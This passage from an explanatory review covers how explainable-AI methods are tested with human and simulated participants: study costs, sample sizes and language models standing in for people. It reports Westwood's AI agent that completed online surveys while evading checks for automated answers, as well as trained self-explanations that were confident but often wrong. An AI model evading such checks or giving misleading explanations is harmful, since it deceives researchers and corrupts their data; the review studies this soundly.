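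*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* includes all three conditions, with eight clinicians choosing insulin doses for 40 patients with no AI, with the AI's dose, and with the dose and an explanation. The study counts a dose as correct if it changes in the same direction as an expert panel's and is within 20% of it. This standard is sensible, but it measures agreement with other doctors rather than patient outcomes. If an explanation led a clinician to a better dose than the panel's, that dose could be counted as incorrect.

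Many researchers do not measure decisions at all. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* examines which types of explanation clinicians value, and *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* compares how understandable and actionable clinicians find each type. The second paper acknowledges that a persuasive explanation of bad advice can create unwarranted trust. Lago and colleagues make an explanation's effect on task performance one of their four criteria for medical devices, but their mammogram example covers only the other three.

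### What the pooled results add

Studies with three analysts or eight clinicians can't settle much, so researchers have combined results across studies. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis covering 4,589 participants. On average, people did better with an AI and its explanations than with no support. But explanations added little beyond the benefit of the AI's output alone, and the type of explanation made no significant difference.

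Haag also found that reported gains tended to be larger in studies with a higher risk of bias, meaning flaws in design or reporting that could distort the results. The true benefit of explanations may therefore be even smaller than the average.

A newer meta-analysis of work by people and AI together looks more favourable at first. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which updates itself as new studies appear, measures "human augmentation", or how much better people perform with an AI than alone. It finds more augmentation when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

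That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the explanation, because experiments with explanations may also use different tasks or better models. *AutoAnalysis* finds more augmentation where the AI alone outperforms people, and it finds that people and AI together did not, on average, beat whichever of the two was better alone. Some of the improvement could come from people following a stronger AI without understanding how it works.

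Explanations can increase this kind of following without making it more selective. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by language models did not clearly improve accuracy. They made people rely more on the AI, and reliance rose at least as much for its wrong predictions as for its right ones. Persuasive explanations also slowed decisions.

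The average effect may be small partly because many explanations tell people things they already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two earlier experiments to estimate how much useful information the explanations could have added. All three explanations reliably improved people's decisions when the task was to spot deceptive texts. But when people judged whether a text was positive or negative, the explanations contained little relevant information that people hadn't already used.

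The difference makes sense because most people can recognise a positive review by reading it but are poor at spotting a fake one. Amarasinghe and colleagues similarly suspect that the fraud analysts look for the same signals as the model. *Explanations are a Means to an End* suggests testing people without explanations first, then choosing explanations that supply what those people lack. The bank could find out which bad loans its officers miss before deciding what the notes should mention.

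### Prediction as a minimum requirement

If explanations rarely improve decisions much, it may seem pointless to keep testing whether people can predict a model's output. Amarasinghe and colleagues argue that people seldom do this at work, and that being able to do it is probably neither necessary nor sufficient for better decisions.

Baer and colleagues defend the test as a "minimal requirement". They argue that an explanation is unlikely to improve decisions in practice if it can't help people predict a model's behavior when they have no other knowledge to draw on. They don't claim that passing the test guarantees success.

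This is a good argument when an explanation is supposed to work by helping people understand the model. But explanations can help in other ways. One of the fraud analysts said that explanations pointed to parts of the data worth a closer look. An analyst might notice a suspicious delivery address this way without getting any better at predicting the risk score. Arora and colleagues' list of words likewise helped people change a model's output without improving their predictions. A failed prediction test is therefore a reason to doubt that an explanation is useful, but a weaker one if the intended users have expertise that the participants lacked.

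Whether predicting a model's output is only a proxy for the real task depends on the user. A loan officer needs to know when the bank's model is wrong, and Liao and colleagues pointed out that a test of prediction doesn't measure this. But an applicant who wants to know whether paying off a loan would get her approved is trying to predict the model's decision. A prediction experiment simplifies her task mainly by using participants who don't need the money.

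Proxy tasks also give researchers control that they lose in a workplace. When professionals do their own jobs, their accuracy depends not only on the explanation but also on their expertise, the quality of the AI's advice and their willingness to follow it. If loan officers made fewer bad loans with the notes, the bank couldn't tell whether they had understood the model or had merely read the applications more carefully. Placebo explanations like those of Amarasinghe and colleagues can distinguish these possibilities, but they take more of the professionals' time, which is scarce and expensive.

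A short experiment at work can still leave out important parts of the job. The fraud analysts normally get regular feedback on their mistakes, but they got none between conditions. With feedback, they might have learned when an explanation was worth reading. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) identifies ten studies that gave people feedback on their performance during the main task, though several of those studies did not include explanations.

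A proxy task can keep the real decision rather than replace it with a prediction. Chen and Talwalkar's matching task kept the choice that peer review organisers have to make, but used simpler documents and less specialised participants. An expert in peer review helped to design it. The bank could similarly recruit adults to approve or refuse loans to past borrowers whose repayment records it already has, showing them the model's score with or without the notes. They would know less about credit than loan officers, but the bank could count how many bad loans they approved and how many good ones they refused.

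## What a study with people costs, and how often one is run

The bank would probably recruit these adults through an online panel, a company with a large pool of people who do short tasks for money. Paying them may be one of the smaller items in its budget. Baer and colleagues used a panel called Prolific for their experiment with shifted highlights, and paid 200 people £3.00 each for an estimated 20 minutes. That is £9.00 an hour, the minimum that Prolific's *What is your pricing?* recommends. The page also lists Prolific's fee, which is a third of the payments for universities and about 43% for businesses. Paying participants £600 would therefore cost a university £800 in total and a bank £857, before tax on the fee.

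Many earlier experiments used Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Pricing* put the fee at 20% of the payments, plus another 20% for jobs with ten or more workers. The last column below applies these fees, which may differ from those the researchers paid at the time.

| Experiment | People | Payment each | All payments | With fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
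| Colin and colleagues, one method on one task | 30 | $1.40 | $42 | $50–59 |
| Baer and colleagues | 200 | £3.00 | £600 | £800 |
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, first experiment | 1,250 | $2.50 | $3,125 | $3,750–4,375 |
| The same, second experiment | 750 | $2.50 | $1,875 | $2,250–2,625 |
| The same, third experiment | 1,000 | $1.50 | $1,500 | $1,800–2,100 |

Colin and colleagues say that testing one heatmap method on one task costs $50, which they call "relatively modest". The figure seems to cover only the 30 people whose answers they would use. They recruited 1,150 people for 24 groups, which comes to about 48 people and $67 in payments per group, before fees.

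The $50 is also enough only if someone has already paid for a baseline group, which sees no heatmaps. Colin and colleagues designed their test so that later researchers could add a method and compare it with the existing groups. That has become harder because Mechanical Turk closed permanently on 30 September 2026, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs* (2026). Anyone who adds a method now has to recruit from a different panel and should pay for a new baseline group there.

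A time limit makes the cost of a study easy to predict. Suppose a standard usability test gives 200 adults 30 questions each, with 60 seconds per question. Each person takes at most half an hour, so at £9.00 an hour the payments come to £900, and a university would pay £1,200 including the fee. A baseline group that sees no explanation would cost the same. Scoring the first explanation would therefore cost £2,400, and each later one would cost £1,200 if the baseline is still valid.

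An ordinary psychology department can afford these sums. The University of Amsterdam (2026) invited proposals from groups of at least three of its psychologists and offered each project up to about €1,000 in Prolific payments, with the fee already covered. That would pay for a study somewhat larger than Baer and colleagues'.

### Design, approval and experts' time

At an invented rate of £30 an hour, £800 buys about 27 hours of a researcher's time. Designing and analysing a study can easily take longer. Baer and colleagues asked each participant to describe the pattern the AI used, and two people independently judged all 200 descriptions. They then went through them all again to mark those that described only the heatmap. At a minute per judgement, this took them about 13 hours between them, not counting time spent settling disagreements.

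Lage and colleagues ran several pilot studies before their alien experiments. They tried different screen layouts and colours, rules written as paragraphs, and rules with the conclusion before the condition. All of these choices affected speed and accuracy, so without the pilots, the researchers might have mistaken the effects of a bad layout for effects of the rules. The pilots also tested more kinds of complexity than the final experiments, and the researchers dropped some that made no difference.

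Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used a small pilot to decide how many people they needed. They also had to build two models of apartment prices with matching outputs, and they needed an apartment with strange features for which both models made the same bad prediction. They couldn't find one in their data, so they invented one with three bathrooms.

Experiments on people usually need approval from an ethics board, and Baer et al., Colin et al. and Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al. all obtained it. Someone who computes a deletion score on images doesn't have to write a consent form or wait for approval.

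Professionals cost more per hour than crowd workers, but getting enough of their time may be harder than paying for it. In the second experiment with fraud analysts, the average times per purchase add up to about 61 hours, including the ten minutes the researchers added for each escalated purchase. At a hypothetical $60 an hour, this would cost about $3,700, not much more than Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues paid participants in their first experiment. But the retailer had only three analysts, so higher pay could not have added a fourth. Chen and Talwalkar also report that the work was hard to organise because the analysts had to take time from their normal jobs.

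### Recruits who drop out of the analysis

Researchers often pay for answers they can't use. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people, 150 for each of six experiments, but only 367 met their criteria, so they had to recruit about 245 people for every 100 they could use. Of those excluded, 527 failed both sets of practice questions, and six passed but took more than five minutes on a single question.

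Colin and colleagues lost a smaller share of their participants, keeping 723 of 1,150. They still excluded more than a third, although they had favoured workers with Amazon's top qualification or a long record of approved work. To be kept, participants had to classify every practice image correctly at the first attempt, answer every question about the instructions correctly, and pass a check in each test, which repeated an image whose answer was still available on the screen.

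Screening people at the start is cheaper. Baer and colleagues turned away anyone who failed a comprehension check twice before they assigned people to groups, and then analysed all 200 people who finished. On Prolific, researchers pay only a small amount for people they screen out this way, and nothing for people who give up.

Early screening also avoids a source of bias. The checks that Colin and colleagues put inside the tests came after they had assigned people to groups. If a confusing kind of heatmap made more people lose interest and fail a check, the people left in that group would be unusually persistent, and the heatmap would look better than it was. A check before assignment can't cause this bias, because nobody has seen the heatmaps yet.

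Strict screening also limits whom the results apply to. If the bank keeps only the 41% of recruits who can pass a practice test, it learns how usable its note is for people like them, but many of its refused applicants will be more like the other 59%.

### How many people a comparison needs

A study can waste its whole budget by recruiting too few people. The number needed depends on how much people's scores vary and on how small a difference the researcher wants to detect:

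people per group = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (s₁² + s₂²) ÷ d²

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the scores in the two groups, and d is the true gap between their averages. The 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% in a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction. The 0.842 gives the study an 80% chance, called its power, of detecting the gap if it exists.

Before their experiment, Baer and colleagues assumed a standard deviation of 0.173 in every group. This is the spread that would result if scores fell evenly between 35% and 95%. With 50 people per group, they could expect to detect a gap of 8.6 points:

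(2.487)² × (0.173² + 0.173²) ÷ 0.086² ≈ 50

They considered this spread a cautious guess, but the real scores varied more, with standard deviations of 0.237 for fully correct highlights and 0.179 for 85% overlap. Given those spreads, 50 people per group could reliably detect only a gap of about 10.4 points. The observed gap between the two groups was 6.6 points, and if that was the true gap, the study had slightly less than an even chance of detecting it. Reaching 80% would have taken about 125 people per group:

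(2.487)² × (0.237² + 0.179²) ÷ 0.066² ≈ 125

Halving the gap quadruples the number of people needed. The next table uses the same two spreads and a cost of £4 per person, including Prolific's fee.

| True gap | People per group | Cost of two groups |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 55 | £440 |
| 6.6 points | 125 | £1,000 |
| 5 points | 218 | £1,744 |
| 3 points | 606 | £4,848 |

A bank that sends thousands of letters might care about a gap of 3 points between two quite good notes, but it would need a study with more than 1,200 people to find out which was better. To check whether one note has a slightly higher fidelity score than the other, it can add more applications to the calculation at almost no cost.

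Asking each person more questions only slightly reduces the number of people needed. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, luck accounted for some of the variation in scores on the 20-question test, but most of it came from real differences between people. Doubling the test to 40 questions of the same difficulty would therefore reduce the number of people needed per group only from 125 to about 110. Since each session also includes 20 practice questions, the longer test would make sessions about 50% longer and raise the study's total cost.

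### More audiences, questions and time limits

The bank's experiment with time limits had 12 groups. At 125 people each, it would need 1,500 people and cost £6,000. If the bank also wanted results for both loan applicants and small-business owners, it would need 24 groups and the cost would rise to £12,000. Testing three types of question on separate people would then require 72 groups and 9,000 people, and cost £36,000.

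Good design can avoid some of this. Lage and colleagues gave every participant all three question types, so the extra types lengthened the sessions without adding groups. The bank can't do the same with rules or time limits, because experience with one would affect how people handled the next.

Whether the bank can afford to test for a reversal depends on how large the reversal is. The test compares the gap between the rules at one time limit with the gap at another, so it involves four groups and twice as much random variation. Detecting a change of 6.6 points would take about 250 people per group. But in the invented example, the short rule led by 20 points at 30 seconds and trailed by 13 at 120 seconds, a change of 33 points. With the spreads that Baer and colleagues observed, about ten people per group would be enough to detect it. Human studies are cheap when an explanation makes a dramatic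 difference, but established methods often differ by less.

Every redesign also needs new people. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues barred earlier participants each time they changed their experiment, so the first three versions took 3,000 people and $6,500 in payments before fees. Testing five drafts of the bank's note one after another, with 125 new people for each, would cost £2,500 even if the bank reused the same baseline.

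### Answers written by AI

Some people on these panels now get their answers from a chatbot. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) gave 250 people a short survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They recorded typing, pasting and switching between browser tabs, and looked for signs of AI use. They suspected that fewer than 10% of participants on Prolific, but more than 80% on Mechanical Turk, had used AI to help write at least one open-ended answer.

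Nobody knows how many of these suspicions were correct, because the researchers had no confirmed cases to check them against. Their method also can't distinguish someone who asked a chatbot to fix their grammar from someone who let it write the whole answer. But pay and subject were the same on both platforms, so the large difference between them is probably due to the people who use them. Mechanical Turk, the worse of the two, has closed.

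Other estimates vary just as widely. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth. Prolific paid for that study and built the detector it used. In the pilot for *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025), 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. That figure is closer to an upper limit, since people also copy text for innocent reasons.

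Most of this evidence concerns written answers. A usability test with multiple-choice questions gives people less reason to consult a chatbot, and a 30-second limit gives them less time. If a share q of participants still rely on a chatbot, and it answers equally well with and without the bank's note, the measured gain is (1 − q) times the real one. When q is 10%, a gain of 20 points shrinks to 18, and the bank needs about 23% more people to detect it. When q is 80%, the gain shrinks to 4 points, and the bank needs 25 times as many people. If the chatbot used the note better than people do, the measured gain could instead be too large.

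A program could also take the whole test in a person's place. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that completed surveys and evaded standard checks for careless or automated answers. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that passing a survey's checks is much easier than keeping a false identity on a panel that tracks its members' devices and behaviour over time. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction is sound. Westwood showed that an agent can complete a survey undetected once it has a link, but did not show how many agents are on the panels.

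Response times are a poor way to detect such agents, which matters for experiments that measure them. One group of researchers suggested that odd timing patterns in their data might come from bots. *Online behavioral studies are safe for now* argued that unusual times do not imply bots. The researchers agreed in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, but they still consider online behavioral studies at risk.

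Countermeasures against participants' use of AI take time and can backfire. Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes, which means adding code to the survey and telling participants that the researchers will see what they type. They also tried disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk, but the quality of the data fell. Asking people on Prolific not to use AI took almost no effort, and no suspected cases remained, although there had been so few before that this could be chance. A stricter option is to watch people in a room, as Xu and Malkin did in a pilot with 88 student volunteers. Online participants often browsed other websites during the survey, but the students didn't, so the pilot was a poor guide to online behaviour.

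*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed researchers who collect written answers from crowd workers. Of 100 with this experience, 44 had noticed AI-generated responses, most often because of the writing style. About 39% of those 44 rejected the submissions, the same share blocked the workers, and 14% treated the answers like any others. According to the survey, dealing with such responses takes researchers considerable time and effort. Rejecting answers because of their style can also deny pay to workers who wrote them without AI.

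Careless people may be a larger source of bad answers than AI. Two researchers quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* are more worried about them. One of the researchers, Sulik, suggests that researchers take their own survey or ask an honest friend to try it, because a frustrating and boring survey encourages carelessness. The bank could do this at almost no cost before paying for a pilot.

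### How often researchers test explanations with people

Studies with people are surprisingly rare, given how little participants can cost. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched Scopus, a large database of research papers, and found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI. Only 253 of these had a title or abstract with a phrase that suggested testing with people. The researchers read those papers and set aside 16 as off topic. Of the rest, 128 reported testing their explanations on people, which is 0.7% of the 18,254.

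Suh and colleagues report that, in an earlier survey by Nauta and colleagues, about one in five of 300 papers from leading AI conferences evaluated their explanations with users. That is nearly 30 times the rate in the larger survey.

Much of the gap probably comes from the search. A paper reached the final stage only if its title or abstract had a word such as "human" or "user" just before a word such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". The list left out "study", so the common phrase "user study" didn't count. Baer and colleagues' paper appeared later, but its abstract would have failed because it describes a "user study" with 200 people and contains none of the required phrases. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' abstract, which mentions 3,800 participants, would also have failed. Suh and colleagues did not read the 18,001 papers that the filter removed, so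 128 is a minimum.

The two surveys' figures are also shares of different sets of papers. The Scopus search included any paper with a term such as "explainable AI" in its title or abstract, which could include a hospital's study that applied SHAP to a diagnostic model without setting out to test it. Papers at leading AI conferences are more likely to propose a new method, and their reviewers may expect more evidence that it works. One in five may therefore be too high for the field as a whole, just as 0.7% is too low.

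Suh and colleagues answer that even if their search had missed nine of every ten human studies, the true rate would still be only 7%. This is fair evidence that such studies are rare, but they had no data on how many the search missed. They could estimate that number by reading a random 300 of the 18,001 rejected papers. If 15 of those had tested people, the rate among the rejected papers would probably be between 3% and 8%, and the best estimate for the whole collection would be about 1,000 studies rather than 128.

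Suh and colleagues cite two smaller surveys. One found no tests with people among 23 papers from a 2017 workshop, and the other found that eight of 25 papers on explainable reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) had included users. The rate depends heavily on which papers a survey includes, but every one of these surveys found that most papers did not test their explanations with people.

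Baer and colleagues attribute the rarity of studies with people partly to cost and time. Payments to crowd workers can't be the whole reason, since two groups of 55 people cost about £440. The work of designing a good test seems a more likely obstacle, and many researchers may not see the need for one. Suh and colleagues found that researchers who ran no human test often considered an explanation obviously clear because it was short or in ordinary language.

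The 128 papers that did involve people also varied in quality. Thirteen did not report how many took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many recruited students, even when the intended users were pilots or doctors. Others asked only whether people thought the output was explainable, or compared it with a plainly worse alternative, such as one full of grammatical errors. Those researchers had already found participants, so adding 20 minutes of questions with known answers would have cost only about £4 more per person at Prolific's rates.

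## Language models in place of participants

Some researchers replace the panel with a language model, which removes the need for wages, consent forms and practice questions. These studies deliberately collect AI-written answers, which would spoil the data from a human panel. The model keeps no memory between runs, so the bank could test every draft of its note on the same model.

To test the notes that go with its loan decisions, the bank would take four steps:

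1. Describe the task to the language model: each application lists six facts, and the loan model approves or refuses it.
2. Show it 20 applications with the loan model's decisions. One version of the prompt includes the notes, and another leaves them out.
3. Show it 20 new applications without notes, and ask what the loan model would decide.
4. Compare the predictions with the loan model's real decisions, and subtract the score without notes from the score with them.

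If the simulated participant gets 15 right after seeing notes and 13 without them, the gain is 10 percentage points. A difference of two answers could easily be luck, so the bank would repeat the test with hundreds of other sets of applications.

### Programs trained to act as users

The first simulated participants were programs simpler than language models. A few researchers had built them for single studies before Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, turned the practice into a general method called SimEvals. They train a separate program for each task and each kind of explanation. The program receives the information a person would see, learns from examples with the right answers, and then answers new questions. Its accuracy shows how much useful information the explanation contains.

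Chen and colleagues compared these programs with people on three tasks. For the first task, the human results come from students in Hase and Bansal's study. For the other two, Chen and colleagues recruited 20 crowd workers for each kind of explanation. A GAM (generalized additive model) adds up one curve per feature, so the curves serve as the explanation.

| Task | Explanation | Trained program | People |
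|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the model's output | LIME | 100% | 81.9% |
| | Anchor | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| | None | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| Say whether raising one feature would raise the output | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| | None | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Detect an error in the training data | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
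| | Model's outputs only | 67.3% | 40.7% |

When one explanation helped the programs far more than another, it also helped people more, but small differences among the programs did not reliably appear among people. On the second task, SHAP raised the program's accuracy by 4.6 points, but people who saw SHAP scored 7.2 points lower than people who saw no explanation, though this difference was not statistically significant. Chen and colleagues warn against reading much into small gaps and against using a program's accuracy to predict how well people will do.

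The match on the first task is weaker evidence than it looks. The programs received an explanation of every case they were tested on, whereas Hase and Bansal hid those explanations from their students because they could give away the answers. LIME's weights roughly add up to the model's output, so a program could score 100% just by learning to add them. And with only three conditions, two unrelated rankings would agree one time in six.

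The third task shows a more practical use of simulation. With SHAP or GAM explanations, the programs were right only about 64% of the time when given a single case, but almost always when given 100 or more. Chen and colleagues therefore showed their crowd workers charts that combined 1,000 cases. Without the simulation, they might have paid for a study that gave participants too little information to find the error.

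### ConSim

A trained program must be retrained for every task, and somebody has to convert each explanation into numbers for it, whereas a language model can read the same words as a person. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) used language models to compare concept-based explanations, which describe a model's internal activity in terms of broader ideas. For a model that guesses people's jobs from their biographies, one such idea might be dentistry, which the explanation would convey by listing the words that activate it most.

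They followed the procedure described above for the bank, with half of the cases chosen because the model got them wrong. They ran it in 24,560 settings, varying the dataset, the model, the explanation method and the wording of the prompt. This cost about $7 with GPT-4o-mini as the simulated participant. Running each setting once with a person would have cost nearly £100,000, at the £4 per participant that Baer and colleagues' design would cost.

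Scores from different settings aren't directly comparable, because some datasets are easier than others. Poché and colleagues therefore treated each setting's ranking of the methods as a vote, and ordered the methods by how many of the others each one beat. The rankings were similar across three language models. Non-negative matrix factorisation came first with all three, and two common methods did about as badly as no explanation or worse.

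The agreement among the three language models shows that the ranking doesn't depend on the quirks of one model. But the models were trained on similar text and may share the same quirks, so their agreement doesn't show that people would rank the methods the same way. Poché and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof of this.

### Solving the task instead of predicting the model

When the categories had their real names, such as "surgeon", explanations made no clear difference to GPT-4o-mini's predictions. Poché and colleagues suspected that the model was inferring each person's job without using the explanations.

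In September 2026, Poché and a largely new team examined this suspicion in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. They broadly reproduced the original ranking, then added two other kinds of explanation (feature attributions and written reasons) and tested four newer language models. Concept-based explanations raised the average score by only one to three points for three of these models. Written reasons didn't reliably help any of the three, and attributions clearly helped only one. Every kind of explanation lowered the average score for the fourth model, Llama-3.1-8B.

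The clearest evidence that the simulated participants took a shortcut comes from film reviews. They had to predict whether a classifier would call each review positive or negative. Given only the names of the two categories, they matched the review's true sentiment more than 90% of the time but the classifier's output only about half the time. The classifier was wrong on half of the chosen reviews, so a participant who ignored it and judged every review correctly would score exactly 50%.

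On several other datasets, the simulated participants scored above 70% with no information about the classifier. They could get at most 50 points from the half of the examples that the classifier got right, so at least 20 had to come from the half it got wrong. This means they made at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, probably because language models and classifiers find many of the same cases confusing. A score of 70% can therefore look like good understanding of a model even when the simulated participant has never seen any of its predictions.

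The quality of the explanation hardly seemed to matter. For a test with dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the dentist category with words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth", while another gave only "Scholarship", "Professor" and "Faculty" as signs that someone was not a dentist. Both methods averaged 71.2%. Telling the language model to reproduce the classifier's answer even when its own answer differed generally lowered the scores.

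People take this shortcut too, which is why Hase and Bansal balanced right and wrong outputs in their test. A language model can take it more often, because it can solve many standard tasks almost perfectly without help. In the replication, explanations helped most when the categories were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance. The bank's loan model might also suit this kind of test, since nobody could work out its decisions from general knowledge alone.

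The replication used language models with at most 15 billion parameters and did not let them reason step by step before answering. Larger models that reason might make better use of explanations, or they might be even better at solving the task directly. GPT-4o-mini gave similar results in the original experiment, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to the four newer models, but neither experiment tested today's strongest models.

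### Hiding the names of the categories

As a remedy, ConSim replaced the category names with codes, so that "surgeon" became "Class_0". A simulated participant can still recognise a surgeon, but this no longer reveals which code to give. With the names hidden, explanations produced clear gains.

The replication showed that these gains need not come from understanding the model. The researchers added an empty explanation that paired each code with its category, such as Class_0 with surgeon, but gave no information about how the classifier recognises surgeons. With it, the simulated participant scored 13.8 points higher than with no explanation and 2.2 points higher than with the best real method. When the category names were visible, it raised the score by only 0.2 points.

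The best real method therefore gained about 11.6 points, and much of that may have come in the same way. A list containing "D.D.S." and "teeth" identifies the code for dentist almost as clearly as the word "dentist" does, so removing the category names from the explanations would not solve the problem.

Hiding explanations during the test, as both experiments did, wouldn't prevent this either. It stops an explanation from giving away the output for a particular case, but the simulated participant has already learned the code from earlier examples and can use it on every later case. A person would benefit from the same code, so the problem is in the test and not only in the use of language models. Hase and colleagues' adjustment for leakage wouldn't automatically catch it, because it checks whether an observer can name an output from the explanation of that same case.

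### How far simulated and human participants agree

Few studies have given the same questions to people and language models. Hong and Roth did so in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, with 28 volunteers and two language models, GPT-3.5 and the stronger GPT-4.1. Explanations raised the volunteers' accuracy by only 2 points. On a larger set of questions, explanations raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by about 30 points and GPT-4.1's by about 15.

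Much of that contrast arises because people had to answer yes or no every time, while the language models could decline to guess, and Hong and Roth counted each refusal as a wrong answer. Explanations mostly made the models decline less often. The table shows one set of results for the weaker model, and the last row estimates what they would have been if the model had guessed at random whenever it declined.

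| GPT-3.5 as simulated participant | Without explanation | With explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 56.6% | 91.4% | 34.8 points |
| Correct when it answered | 84.3% | 88.2% | 3.9 points |
| Correct overall, refusals counted as wrong | 47.6% | 80.7% | 33.1 points |
| Correct overall, refusals replaced by guesses | 69.3% | 85.0% | 15.7 points |

The same adjustment cuts the stronger model's gain on these questions from about 15 points to about 7. Both are still well above people's 1-point gain on a smaller sample of the same kind of question, so the rules account for only part of the difference.

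On the questions that people also answered, the weaker model matched the volunteers' answers 60.1% of the time without explanations and 59.1% with them. The stronger model was no closer to people, matching their answers 56.6% of the time in both conditions when averaged over the seven kinds of question.

Two coin tosses agree half the time. Two participants whose mistakes are unrelated agree somewhat more often, because both are often right. If people are right 61% of the time and a language model is right 80% of the time, for instance, they would agree on about 57% of answers. Agreement near 60% is therefore little more than we would expect from a model that has nothing in common with people except some ability to do the task.

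A bank choosing between notes cares less about whether a language model matches people's individual answers than about whether the same things help both. The evidence on that is limited and not encouraging. Explanations helped people most on the questions with added background facts, but helped the stronger language model least on those questions. The model gained only 1 or 2 points because it already answered most of them correctly without an explanation. However, the differences in how much explanations helped people across question types could be due to chance.

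Hong and Roth's later study, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used only language models as participants. The models being explained answered questions about short passages, and GPT-5-mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. Explanations that gave step-by-step reasoning raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 18 to 24 percentage points, depending on the model. Explanations that quoted the most influential sentence raised it by 10 to 17 points, and those that picked out single words made almost no difference.

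They then checked whether the reasoning conveyed anything specific to the model that wrote it. Llama's reasoning made predictions about Llama 24 points more accurate, but it also improved predictions about two other models by an average of 18.2 points. About three-quarters of its benefit seems to come from information about the passage, which would help predict any competent model's answers. Test scores that include this shared benefit greatly overstate how much the reasoning reveals about Llama.

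Automated tests can give conflicting results. Hong and Roth also trained small models to imitate the larger ones, with and without explanations. Step-by-step reasoning tended to help the small models most where it also most helped GPT-5-mini's predictions. For feature-attribution explanations, the two tests' results were weakly or even negatively related. Hong and Roth leave open how closely either test matches what people do.

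### When better simulators reverse the result

The choice of simulated participant can also determine whether an explanation appears to help. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) searched for odd behaviour in language models and tested its causes by editing the prompt. One model, asked about code that generates random numbers, misstated the range of the numbers in 26 of 30 attempts. After the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30 attempts.

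They collected thousands of such cases and used them to train two language models to explain their own behaviour. Five other models, from the fairly small Gemma-3-12B to the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8, then predicted whether particular edits would change the explained model's behaviour. Each predicted once from the original conversation alone and once with an explanation added.

Explanations from before the training made no difference to the simulators' accuracy, while those from after it helped the weaker simulators and made the stronger ones less accurate. Karvonen and colleagues found that the trained explanations were confident and specific but often wrong. A convincing mistake could easily make the strong simulators worse because they already predicted well from the conversation, whereas the weak ones had less accuracy to lose.

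If the bank used only a weak simulator, it would conclude that the training had improved the explanations, but if it used only a strong one, it would conclude the opposite. Using both would show that the results conflict, but not which simulator better resembles a loan applicant. An applicant may know less about loans than either simulator, but she knows things about her own finances that aren't in the application.

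A result is easier to interpret if it holds across several strong simulators. Karvonen and colleagues also gave Opus 4.8 the output of three tools that read a model's internal activity, and none of them improved its predictions. Models from two other developers gave similar results. A likely reason, according to the researchers, is that one tool's output often described both the feature that an edit would change and the behaviour in question, but almost never stated that one caused the other. People might fail for the same reason, though nobody has tested them on this task.

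### Why a language model's score need not transfer to people

The first difference between language models and people is their background knowledge. A language model is trained on large amounts of text about films, medicine and credit, while many loan applicants have never thought about how a bank calculates risk. An explanation that adds nothing to what the model learned in training could therefore teach an applicant a great deal. An explanation can also help the model but not the applicant if it uses technical terms the applicant doesn't know.

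Language models and people also differ in memory. A language model has its whole prompt available when it answers, including all 20 examples and every note, while people forget. Bin Rawshan and colleagues found that working from memory lowered people's accuracy with rules but not measurably with weights. A simulated participant with both the rules and the weights in its prompt would not show that difference.

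Reading speed matters too, because usability depends on a time limit. A language model can process either of the bank's two rules in a moment, so it would probably favour the long one even with a 30-second limit, when people do better with the short one.

The bank could try to imitate a 30-second deadline by giving the simulated participant only the first 120 words of each rule, which is about how much someone reads in that time at 240 words a minute. But a person in a hurry might skim, or jump to the line about missed payments. The bank could also limit how much the language model writes before it answers, but no fixed number of words corresponds to 30 seconds of human thought. To set either limit sensibly, the bank would have to time people first.

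Human participants can also vary widely, as Baer and colleagues' did even when they all had accurate heatmaps. Running one language model 50 times is much like questioning the same reader 50 times. The answers may give an estimate of the average, but they can't reliably show how many applicants a note would confuse.

Running the language model more times makes the estimate of its own gain more precise, and with enough runs even a gain of one point becomes statistically significant. But more runs don't change the difference between the model's gain and the human one.

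### Screening designs before a human study

Chen and colleagues designed SimEvals to help researchers choose what to test with human participants, not to replace them. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, likewise describes replacing participants as unrealistic for now, partly because cognitive biases also affect people's decisions, but it recommends simulation for trying out designs quickly.

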